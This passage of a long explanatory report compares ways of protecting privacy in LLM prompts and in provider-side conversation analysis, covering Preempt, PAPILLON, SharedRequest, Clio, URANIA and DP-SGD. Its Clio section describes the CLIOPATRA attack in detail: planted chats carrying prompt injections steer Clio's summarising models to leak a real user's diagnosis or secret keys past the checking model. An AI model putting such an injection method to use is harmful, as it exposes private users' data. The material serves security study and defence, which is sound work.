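| 0.1 | 5.8% | 40% | 441% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 87% |
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 1,267% |

A median error of 4.1% is acceptable for a rough household budget but too large for a tax return. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the worst answers were further off without protection than with it. The researchers suggest that noise may steady the model and prevent extreme answers.

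### Names that slip through

Encryption protects only what the tagger has marked. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that Preempt caught 97% of the names, ages and amounts in the translation tests, and 92% of the characters' names in summaries of books and films. A summary had about eight names, so if the misses were independent, about half the summaries would still contain at least one real name.

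The tagger scored close to 100% for names in English, German and French on samples from its training dataset, so it seems to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. It also tended to miss unusual names, such as "Co-tan", which identify people best. The researchers correctly point out that taggers will improve and that the encryption is sound whatever the tagger does, but the encryption doesn't help a user whose name the tagger misses.

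PAPILLON, which Siyan Li and others introduced in 2024, doesn't rely on replacing items one by one. A small model on the user's device writes a new prompt without the private details and sends it to a more capable model. It then uses the reply to write the final answer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two programs, with GPT-4o as the provider's model:

| Test | No protection | Preempt | PAPILLON |
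|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German, sentences with names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| Translation into French, sentences with sums of money | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |
| Questions about summaries: similarity to the unprotected answer | – | 0.934 | 0.854 |
| Private items caught in translation | – | 97% | 71% |

The translation scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with a human translation. The preprint makes clear that the figures in the last row are the shares caught. The conference paper mistakenly calls them "leakage", which would make Preempt the worse of the two.

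Translation suits Preempt because a translator needs every word of a sentence but doesn't need to know whom it is about. PAPILLON can drop the task when it rewrites a prompt. When the researchers asked for a German translation of a sentence about a 16-year-old hanged in Iran, PAPILLON's local model instead wrote a request for information about international law on sentencing minors to death. The researchers acknowledge that someone else might get better results from PAPILLON.

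The test on summaries is harder to judge because the better method depends on what needs to stay secret. PAPILLON sent only a question, and 80% of its questions named a character. Preempt sent the whole summary with most of the names changed. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count the named characters as a failure of PAPILLON, but a provider that receives the whole plot can probably recognise the book. Preempt protected names better, but PAPILLON sent much less of the story.

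### A bound that any program would meet

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues support Preempt with a theorem about a guessing game. An attacker picks two prompts that differ only in the protected items. Preempt processes one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's *advantage* is 2 × Pr[right guess] − 1, so it is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The theorem states that

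advantage ≤ e<sup>lε</sup> + a negligible amount

Here l is the largest difference between a figure in one prompt and the matching figure in the other, and the negligible amount covers the chance of breaking the encryption. Neither l nor ε can be negative, so the right-hand side is always at least 1, and the advantage can't exceed 1. Every program therefore satisfies the theorem, including one that sends the prompt unchanged. The preprint has the same bound, and the conference version uses it again for prompts in which the tagger misses some items.

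The proof goes wrong where it replaces the probability of a right guess with 1, the highest value it could have. The definition of metric differential privacy gives a better limit:

advantage ≤ (e<sup>lε</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>lε</sup> + 1) + a negligible amount

For ages one year apart and ε = 0.5, the first term is 0.24, so the attacker guesses right at most 62% of the time. For ages 20 years apart, the first term is 0.9999. Preempt therefore has a real guarantee for figures that are close together, though the published theorem doesn't establish it.

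Neither version of the theorem covers the unmarked words in the prompt. The attacker has to choose two prompts in which those words are the same, so the game doesn't test whether "debts since her cancer treatment" identifies Maria.

### What a provider learns from many prompts

Preempt's encryption is deterministic and uses one key per user, so Maria Keller becomes Paula Brandt in every prompt. Within a prompt, the replacement has to be consistent so that the model can treat two mentions as the same person. But consistency across prompts lets the provider link all the prompts about "Paula Brandt" and build a profile. One prompt might mention her street and another her employer, and together these could identify Keller.

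The link also makes the noise less protective. Preempt applies the user's chosen ε afresh to each prompt, so 100 linked prompts with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 50. Each noisy age has a standard deviation of 5.6 years, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.6 years, so a provider that averages them will usually get within a year or so of Maria's true age.

Preempt could prevent this by storing the first noisy age and sending it again. The researchers decided against keeping records, partly because stored personal data would be a risk and would make it harder to honor a user's right to have data deleted. An easier improvement might be to change the false names from one conversation to the next. Format-preserving encryption accepts an extra input, called a tweak, that could do this, but the program would need to match each tweak to its conversation.

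### Noise on words and letters

Earlier programs applied metric differential privacy to every word. A method that Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and others published in 2020 turns each word into an embedding, adds noise to it, and sends the word whose embedding is closest to the result, so "doctor" might become "nurse". This needs no tagger, but the program is as likely to change "not" or the name of a drug as the name of a patient. Each word also uses up some ε, so the guarantee for a whole prompt weakens as the prompt gets longer.

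Later methods choose each replacement from a list of similar words, but the model's answers can still get much worse. In *SharedRequest*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on multiple-choice business questions. GPT-4o scored 0.899 on the original questions. At ε = 1, it scored 0.390 with one method and 0.473 with another. At ε = 5, the scores were still only 0.435 and 0.649.

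Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, add noise to individual characters. Their program keeps each character with probability e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. The user then asks the provider's model to repair the text before doing the task. A model can easily recover "Please call a doctor" from "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" because few other sentences would fit, but it is much less likely to recover a damaged surname.

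The researchers tested this on 1,304 medical records, using GPT-4o mini to repair the text. They counted names, places, phone numbers and similar identifiers as sensitive.

| ε per character | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 83% | 34% |
| 6.5 | 89% | 64% |

They recommend 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the repaired and original texts were about 80% similar when compared by their embeddings. The method has a clear advantage over a tagger because it also scrambles identifiers that nobody thought to list, such as a hospital's internal reference numbers.

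The formal guarantee is very weak at this setting because ε adds up over the characters. A six-letter surname has a total ε of 33, which lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of about 200 trillion. The protection therefore depends on GPT-4o mini's poor performance at guessing names. A second attempt at repair raised the share of sensitive words restored from 17.9% to only 19.3%, but a provider can keep the text and try again with a much better model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise users to choose ε by testing against a strong model.

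A list of names would help an attacker even more. In one of the paper's examples, the surname Chervy becomes "Ch%r$y", which could also have been Cherry or Sherry. At ε = 5.5, each matching letter makes a name 245 times as likely to be the original. Chervy matches in four places, so it is about 15 million times as likely as a six-letter name that matches in one. A provider with a list of patients could therefore be almost certain that the original was Chervy, unless the list had another name as similar as Cherry. The researchers acknowledge that lists weaken the protection, but they treat this as a different kind of attack and did not test it.

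### Hiding among decoys

Mai and colleagues propose SharedRequest, a system that leaves the real prompt intact and mixes it with false ones. Suppose a user wants career advice for someone in cybersecurity. She marks "cybersecurity" as private and lists alternatives, such as nursing and accountancy. Her device encrypts the real word so that only the provider can read it, and sends everything to an intermediary, which doesn't learn which word is real.

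The middle party groups her request with others for the same kind of advice. If a request has several private details, a small language model discards implausible-sounding combinations. The middle party then shuffles the real and false prompts together and sends them to the provider. The provider answers them all without knowing who asked what, and encrypts each answer so that only the right user can read it.

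With SharedRequest, the answers are nearly as good as usual because the provider's model receives the exact question. On the business questions, GPT-4o scored 0.900 with SharedRequest and 0.899 without it. The score fell to 0.848 when users first shortened their prompts so that more of them matched. The best word-replacement method scored 0.712 at ε = 1, even after the researchers adapted it to choose from the same alternatives.

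The middle party produced between 8 and 52 plausible combinations on average, depending on the settings. When it chose decoys at random, models trained to pick out the real prompts scored about 80%. Discarding implausible decoys cut that score to 63% or less. In another test, GPT-5.2 inferred users' private details about as well against SharedRequest as against three of the other methods, but up to 20% better than against the noisiest one. SharedRequest therefore gains some of its accuracy by leaking more information.

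These attackers judged how natural the prompts sounded and did not look anything up. A prompt about a scientist who switched from studying bird calls to whale song might have ten convincing decoys, but a web search would find a real scientist only for the original. The decoys work best for details that many people share, such as an occupation.

Users also have to trust the middle party not to cooperate with the provider, and they must notice for themselves what is private. Pooling cut the cost by a factor of up to 5.6 compared with each user sending her own decoys, but a pooled request could still cost several times as much as an ordinary one. Users can share the cost only if others are asking similar questions.

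### Letting a local model decide what matters

Preempt treats a name the same way whether the user wants a translation or advice about a family quarrel. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the right treatment depends on what the user is trying to do, an idea close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. They removed one private statement at a time from 384 prompts that each contained five, and had a separate model score the answers.

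When users wanted the model to carry out a task, removing facts about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average. Removing health details from these prompts raised it by 0.19, so users could have left them out without lowering the score. Replacing health details with false ones scored 14 points lower than removing them, presumably because the model then solved the wrong problem. In personal conversations, false health details scored slightly higher than none, since the model could still respond with sympathy.

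Some statements can also be inferred from each other. If a program removes the statement that the user is a student but leaves a mention of her exams, a reader can still guess that she is a student. The program therefore has to consider such statements together.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to apply these lessons on the user's device. It finds the private statements, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and puts the missing details back into the reply. It has one mode that favours usefulness and another that favours privacy. In the first, the answers were at least as good as without protection for 86.8% of 200 test prompts, but the model kept 63% of the private statements it found. In the second, 40.5% of the private statements still reached the provider.

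Missed detections account for most of the 40.5%. Veilmind-4B found only 72.7% of the private statements, so about 27% were sent undetected. It kept 18% of those it did find, which adds another 13%. Improving detection would therefore help more than improving its decisions about which statements to keep.

In its privacy mode, Veilmind-4B leaked slightly more than a tuned version of PAPILLON but gave much better answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the comparison and had also been Veilmind-4B's teacher model, which may have favoured Veilmind-4B. Veilmind-4B also has no formal privacy guarantee, so a user can't put an upper limit on what an unusual prompt might leak.

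### Does protecting words protect meaning?

Mao and Zhao (2026), in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons*, give the example of Alice, who moves $50,000 out of her savings to pay medical debts after a serious diagnosis. A program can change her name and the sum, and the sentence will still describe someone who is ill and in financial trouble. They argue that any method that preserves the meaning so the model can answer well also leaves clues for reconstructing the original.

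Language models are good at using such clues. GPT-4o mini restored 70% of the ordinary words in the scrambled medical records, and those words include most of the diagnoses. In the PAPILLON test, GPT-4o answered questions about characters without seeing the summaries, because its training had already covered the books and films. In Maier and colleagues' test on court judgments, a language model could sometimes identify the name a label had replaced.

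These results measure different things. An attacker may recover the exact words, the person's identity or the sensitive fact, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. Most tests of prompt protection count the words an attacker recovers. Maria Keller might not care whether the provider can reconstruct her sentence, as long as it can't connect her with cancer.

The methods would treat her prompt very differently. Preempt hides her name but sends "cancer treatment" unchanged. Scrambling letters hides her surname fairly well, but the model has to recover the word "cancer" to be useful. SharedRequest can hide cancer among other illnesses if she marks it as private. PAPILLON or Veilmind-4B might leave out the cancer, and then the advice won't mention help available to cancer patients.

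Mao and Zhao try to avoid this by changing what the text is about. Their program, CROSS-MAP, uses a local model to turn a text into one with the same structure about something harmless, and keeps a dictionary of the substitutions. For example, "The thief robs the bank" could become "the waiter wipes the table". The provider's model can still work out how the people and things in the text relate, and the user's device uses the dictionary to restore the original words in the reply. Mao and Zhao report that attackers reconstructed fewer texts than with earlier methods, and that the answers were better.

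This can work only if the answer depends on the structure of the text. Mao and Zhao's own analysis, which assumes structure and meaning are independent, favours CROSS-MAP only when the task depends little enough on meaning. A model can't tell Maria which benefits she can claim if the prompt it receives is about a waiter. For translation or sorting, a program can often protect the words with little loss. For advice about an illness, the prompt has to describe the illness to the provider's model, so a program can at most hide whose illness it is.

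### What a decisive comparison would measure

The published results can't be used to rank these methods fairly, because the papers use different prompts, provider models and definitions of a leak, and their values of ε don't measure the same thing. In Preempt, ε applies to a unit of distance, such as a year of age. In the scrambled records it applies to a single character, and in SharedRequest to a swap between listed alternatives.

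A better test would use real prompts from volunteers who had said in advance which facts they wanted to hide. Every method would process the same prompts, at several settings, for the same provider model. The researchers would also need to compare the results with those from the unprotected prompt and from a small local model answering by itself, since PAPILLON and Veilmind-4B already require a local model. If the local model's answers are nearly as good as the provider's, the user has no reason to send the prompt.

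The attackers should have the best available models, web search, a full description of each method, and several months of prompts from each user. They would separately try to name the person, recover the original words, and state the hidden fact. They would also guess from the subject alone, so that the researchers could subtract correct guesses that didn't depend on the protected prompt. Distinguishing a method that exposes 1% of people from one that exposes 3% would take about 770 people per method.

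Specialists such as doctors and lawyers should judge whether each answer would lead the user to the same decision as the answer to the unprotected prompt. A model that helped train one of the programs should not be the judge. The researchers should also report the cost and the delay, and give leakage and usefulness for the same setting. Preempt would probably do well on translation. Medical advice would be the hardest test for every method, because the answer often depends on the fact that the user most wants to hide.

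## Can many conversations be summarised without exposing one?

A provider studying what its users talk about has an easier task than a user trying to protect one prompt, because the provider needs patterns across thousands of conversations and doesn't depend on any single one. Anthropic has built a system that sorts conversations into groups and reports only on the groups, an approach similar to k-anonymity. Google has built one that adds noise under differential privacy.

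### From a private chat to a published topic

Most research calls Anthropic's system Clio, though the company now calls it Anthropic Insights. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic built it to learn how people use its models and to catch misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Having staff read the chats would invade users' privacy, and people send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read.

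Suppose a 47-year-old man tells Claude that he has epilepsy and asks whether he can drive after a seizure. Clio would handle his chat in five steps:

1. **Describe.** A small, cheap model reads the chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. It might write "the user asks about driving after a seizure".
2. **Group.** Another model turns each description into an embedding, and a standard method called k-means puts similar embeddings together. (The k here is the number of groups.) The man's chat might join others about driving with a medical condition.
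3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group, along with some from outside it for contrast. It writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. **Check.** A model rates each summary from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes summaries rated 1 or 2.

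The third step follows the logic of k-anonymity. If the minimum is 50, every published summary covers at least 50 chats. But the rows in a k-anonymous group have identical quasi-identifiers, whereas the chats in a Clio group are only similar, so the model that writes the summary could still include a detail that appears in only one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees, including k-anonymity, are hard to apply to such rich text. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests of the results.

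In Clio's main privacy test, the checking model found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations and 1.5% of the descriptions. It rated no group summary below 4. In a separate test of its accuracy, the model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 summaries, about half of which contained made-up private details. These are good results for ordinary conversations, but they don't show what happens when someone tries to make Clio reveal a secret, or whether the checking model detects kinds of private detail that its designers didn't think of.

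Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Anthropic has also used it to find networks of accounts generating spam. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The five steps therefore hide individual users from readers of Anthropic's research, but not from these staff.

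### Forty-nine fake chats and one real one

Clio's minimum group size protects someone only if the other people in the group are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could fake them. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop its rival to Clio, but the experiments are detailed enough for others to check.

Suppose the attacker knows that a 47-year-old man has had seizures and has asked Claude about them, and wants to know his diagnosis. If Clio's minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends Claude 49 chats about a 47-year-old man with seizures. Clio then publishes a summary only if a real chat joins them and brings the group to 50. The minimum therefore helps the attacker, because a published summary shows that the group contains a real chat.

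The planted chats also contain instructions aimed at Clio's own models, a technique called *prompt injection*. These cause the description of each planted chat to include an instruction to the summarising model, which then puts the medical history of the group's one real patient in its summary.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, with invented medical chats, and attacked 100 of the invented ones, one at a time. Each included a patient's age, sex, symptoms and one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, as well as the list of diseases. The researchers ran Clio with four families of language models and let the attacker abstain if no summary matched what he knew.

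| Models running Clio | Real chat joined the planted ones | Attacker abstained | Correct when he answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 35% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 46% | 81% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 83% | 100% |

Without Clio's summaries, a language model guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the patients. The paper's headline figure, that the attack works on up to 65% of chats, is for Qwen. The figure for Claude, which Anthropic uses to run Clio, was 17%. But an attack that rarely produces an answer can still do serious harm if its answers are always correct.

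The attack can only reveal the disease if the first step leaves it in the description. Claude Haiku 3, the small model in the Claude version, left it in 49% of its descriptions. That model dates from 2024, and a newer one might remove more or ignore planted instructions more reliably. The invented chats also stated the disease outright, which many real ones wouldn't.

The attack can also extract information other than medical facts. In a smaller test, the researchers invented 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret key for an online service. An attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered 56 of the keys. Each request included an instruction for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to steal.

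### What happens with 100,000 chats

Real studies use far more than 1,000 chats, and the attack gets harder as the number grows, because the real chat has more groups it could join. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The last figure is two patients out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain victims amount to a serious breach, which is the usual standard in security research and suits a system that promises to protect everyone.

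Random sampling makes the attack harder still. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during a study period and the provider analyses 250,000 of them, or 1 in 400. To get 49 planted chats into the sample, the attacker has to send about 19,600 chats. The chance that the provider samples the victim's chat is also only 1 in 400. Even if the attack worked 2% of the time when that chat was sampled, it would expose a chosen victim about once in 20,000 attempts.

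But this protection depends on the provider analysing a small share of the conversations. If a study of a rare subject sampled a quarter of the relevant chats, the attacker would need to send only about 200 chats, and the victim's would have a 25% chance of being included.

### Why the checker missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final check out of these attacks and tested it separately. Across the four model families, the attacker had extracted a disease from 163 summaries. The checker rated none of these summaries 1 or 2 and gave more than half of them a 5, so Clio would have published them all. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker for every family made no difference.

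The checker explained its ratings by noting that the summaries contained no names or places, only common facts such as age and sex. This is reasonable if a summary is judged by itself. Thousands of 47-year-old men have epilepsy, and Clio's scale accepts details that fit a few thousand people. The summary exposes one man only to someone who knows that the other 49 chats are fake, and the checker doesn't have that information.

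Because a human reviewer might notice a strange summary, the researchers also tried a disguised attack that makes the summary look like an ordinary research request about the disease. At most 15% of these summaries mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the disguised attack succeeded on 25% of the patients, almost as many as the undisguised attack, and was still always right when it gave an answer.

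Annamalai and colleagues think planted chats could also work against similar systems at OpenAI and Microsoft, but they did not attack those systems. OpenAI's system sorts chats using fixed labels and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. A model that can only choose a label can't repeat a secret from a chat, so any leak would have to come from the totals. An attacker with 99 accounts could perhaps learn whether one more person's chat had received a certain label.

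### Anthropic's reply and the August audit

The researchers told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. They report that the company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and was considering better filters and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic cautiously widened access for outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations per team. The teams never saw the conversations, and Anthropic staff read every group summary before sharing it. Anthropic then published the summaries.

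Before the release, Anthropic gave the summaries to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in attacking such systems. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on offer. The lab was "unable to reidentify any users" and found no other leak that Anthropic had committed to preventing. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

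The audit is good evidence that an outsider who only reads the summaries will struggle to identify anyone. Outsiders identified some participants in the interviews Anthropic published in 2025, but those transcripts contained people's own accounts of their work, whereas a Clio summary combines many chats.

Anthropic also set a demanding standard for what counts as a leak. It used the EDPB's three draft tests and the UK regulator's motivated intruder, equipped with the best available AI models. But it excluded some weaknesses. For example, if a group of 100 chats shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated, even though Clio withheld that count. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it helps to expose someone.

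The audit could not test planted chats, because the lab received summaries of conversations that had already taken place. Anthropic considered such attacks separately and judged them possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to send the chats or what question Clio would be used to answer. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, end up in the same group and get past automated and human review.

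Annamalai and colleagues object that this overlooks people close to a study. The outside researchers know their own questions in advance, and they or their acquaintances might plant chats. To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic reviews each study's design and first runs it on WildChat. That would reveal a suspicious question, but not an ordinary one whose author had told a friend about it in advance. The critics add that Clio's safety then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many chats, perhaps millions, which they say malicious users already do routinely.

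Anthropic has the stronger case for large random samples whose dates stay secret. Its case is weaker for narrow studies, on which the audit provides no evidence. A higher minimum would help. If the minimum were 1,000 and the summarising model still read only 50 descriptions, the attacker would need 999 planted chats in the sample, and the model would read the victim's description only 5% of the time.

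The privacy researcher Desfontaines suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic samples conversations and was probably not sharing the results publicly. The second reason doesn't apply to the pilot, whose results anyone can download. He also thinks organisations that don't use provable protection should at least explain why. Anthropic does so in some detail in its appendix.

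### Grouping conversations with noise

Google's system, URANIA, is designed so that its protection doesn't depend on who sent the other chats. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, keep Clio's general plan but add noise in three places:

1. **Group centres.** As in Clio, a model describes each chat and the system turns the description into an embedding. A differentially private version of k-means then chooses the centres of the groups, so no single chat can move them much. Each chat joins the nearest centre.
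2. **Group sizes.** URANIA adds noise to the number of chats in each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small.
3. **Keywords.** A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to every count and keeps the most frequent.

Another model then writes the summary from those keywords alone. It never reads a chat or a description, so its work is ordinary processing of a private result and adds nothing to ε. If ε<sub>c</sub>, ε<sub>size</sub> and ε<sub>hist</sub> are the amounts for the centres, sizes and keywords, then

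ε = ε<sub>c</sub> + ε<sub>size</sub> + ε<sub>hist</sub>

The keyword counts add ε<sub>hist</sub> to the total ε only once, however many groups there are, because each chat is in just one group. If the keyword list is also drawn from the private chats, creating it adds to the total as well.

Now suppose the attacker plants the 49 chats in URANIA. Differential privacy limits the effect of the man's chat even if all the others in his group are fakes. The man's chat raises the group's size from 49 to 50, but the noise hides a difference of one. The chat also raises the count for "epilepsy" from 0 to 1. At ε<sub>hist</sub> = 1, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, because the system has to hide up to five keywords per chat. "Epilepsy" is only slightly more likely to be among the top keywords than any other disease on the list.

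Planted instructions don't help the attacker much either. They can affect which keywords the model picks for the attacker's own chats, but the model processes the man's chat separately, and the summarising model never receives the instructions. Knop and Liu (2025) make a stronger claim in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. They write that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, but this is true only if ε is small.

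Annamalai and colleagues tested this by attacking a simplified version of URANIA. They put every disease on the keyword list and removed the minimum group size, two changes that favour the attacker.

| Models | Correct answers, URANIA at ε = 25 | Correct answers, URANIA at ε = 50 | Correct answers, Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 | 35% | 58% | 100% |
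| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

At ε = 50 there is so little noise that a count of 1 can stand out clearly from a count of 0. At ε = 25 the formal guarantee is still almost meaningless, since it lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of 72 billion. But the noise at this level made the attacker's answers unreliable, because URANIA often named a disease that nobody in the group had. Annamalai and colleagues did not test smaller values of ε, for which the guarantee would be meaningful.

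Liu and colleagues ran their own test on 200 sets of 100 invented chats. Half of the sets included one sensitive chat, and the researchers tried to tell from the summaries which sets had it. They scored 0.53 for URANIA at ε = 21 and 0.58 for a simplified copy of Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always right. With only 200 sets, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small, so the test shows little, and URANIA's proof is better evidence for it.

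### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues measured the loss of quality on a public collection of chats by checking how many of the simplified Clio's topics URANIA also found. The totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

At the strongest privacy setting, URANIA missed more than nine in ten topics, yet ε = 5 still allows a 1% suspicion to grow to 60%. The main cause of the missed topics was the private version of k-means. As the noise grew, it placed many centres far from any chats, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Small topics are probably the first to disappear, though the test did not show which ones were lost. Losing small topics would be a serious drawback for a provider looking for rare forms of misuse.

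The surviving summaries can also be vague. When a user asked whether the model spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on its keyword list.

Even so, a language model that compared the two systems' summaries preferred URANIA's in 62–70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored their summaries separately, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would care more about the lost detail.

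URANIA's privacy unit is one conversation, although Knop and Liu introduce ε as a limit on a single user's contributions. The published ε therefore understates the risk to frequent users, such as a patient who asks about the same illness for months. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. Clio does at least require a minimum number of accounts in each group, so one heavy user cannot form a group alone.

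### A much smaller ε in practice

Google has since used URANIA on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million chats in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. The researchers sorted the chats into roughly 800 groups and counted the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user had asked to remove an object. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, and they dropped groups of fewer than 50 chats as an extra precaution. At that ε, a 1% suspicion about one conversation can rise to only 1.04%. A user with ten conversations in the data would have a total ε of at most 0.4.

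Random sampling may explain much of the difference from the earlier tests. If a provider includes each chat with probability p, keeps its choices secret and analyses the sample with a given ε, the guarantee for everyone whose chat might have been included is

ε<sub>total</sub> = ln(1 + p(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1))

With ε = 5 and one chat in 3,600 sampled, the total ε is about 0.04. Sampling protects Clio's users in the same way, but Anthropic can't turn that into a guarantee because it has no ε for the later steps.

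The image study shows that a provider can publish useful results with a very small ε, at least for broad questions. Its groups averaged about 2,600 chats, whereas Tamkin and colleagues assumed about 100 when they estimated Clio's costs. Newer methods, including the competing system SHIP, may lose less detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods for the task, including URANIA.

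Neither Clio nor URANIA hides conversations from the provider. A separate Google system is meant to hide them by running the language model inside sealed hardware and releasing only differentially private totals. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect the software to confirm that the server does nothing else with the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design, which is intended for data from large numbers of users' devices. Users would still have to trust the hardware, but they would rely much less on the provider's staff and internal rules.

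### Testing both systems on the same conversations

The existing tests don't show which approach is better. Annamalai and colleagues attacked both systems but did not compare how useful the results were. Liu and colleagues compared usefulness, but used a simplified copy of Clio and no planted chats.

An independent lab could run the full versions of Clio and URANIA on the same 250,000 donated conversations, using the same language models. It would add invented chats containing known secrets to serve as targets. The lab would run Clio with minimum group sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000, and URANIA with several values of ε from 0.1 to 10, counted per user as well as per conversation. It would run everything once on all the chats and once on a small random sample, to separate the effect of sampling from that of the systems.

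Three teams would attack the summaries. The first would see only what was published, like the lab at Imperial College. The second could plant chats from a limited number of accounts but wouldn't know the dates or the question. The third would know the dates and the question, like a friend of one of the outside researchers. Each team would have to say when it was confident, and the lab would subtract the success rate of guesses made without the summaries from the team's own rate. If no attack succeeded on 3,000 targets, the true success rate would probably be below 0.1%.

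To measure usefulness, people would label a large random sample of the donated conversations by hand. The lab could then check how many topics, including rare ones, each system found and how accurate its counts were. If Clio with a higher minimum withstood all three teams and found far more topics than URANIA at a small ε, Anthropic would have good reason to do without a formal guarantee. If URANIA found nearly as many, providers would have little reason to trust that attackers can't plant enough chats.

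## Can a third-party model learn from private records?

A provider can learn what people ask about from a summary of many conversations, but the summary doesn't make the model better at a particular job. A hospital that wants letters drafted in its own style, or an insurer that wants new claims sorted like old ones, has to let a model learn from real records. Differential privacy can be applied at three points, and the choice determines who sees the records.

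| Method | Who sees the exact records | Whom the guarantee holds against |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | whoever trains the model | anyone who uses or downloads the trained model |
| Noisy vote over many prompts | whoever runs the model | anyone who reads the answers |
| Synthetic text chosen by a local vote | only the organisation that already holds them | the outside provider and anyone who reads the synthetic text |

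### One step of private training

Training repeats one step many times. Each time, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a *gradient* for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. The computer then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. An unusual record can have a very large gradient, so one patient's note can noticeably change the model.

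The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), limits this. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, give the calculation for a batch of gradients g<sub>i</sub>:

g̃ = Σ g<sub>i</sub> / max(1, ‖g<sub>i</sub>‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²)

‖g<sub>i</sub>‖ is the gradient's length. Clipping scales any gradient longer than the limit C down to length C. N is noise drawn separately for each parameter from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.

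Suppose a model has only two parameters, the batch has four patients' notes, and C and σ are both 1.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

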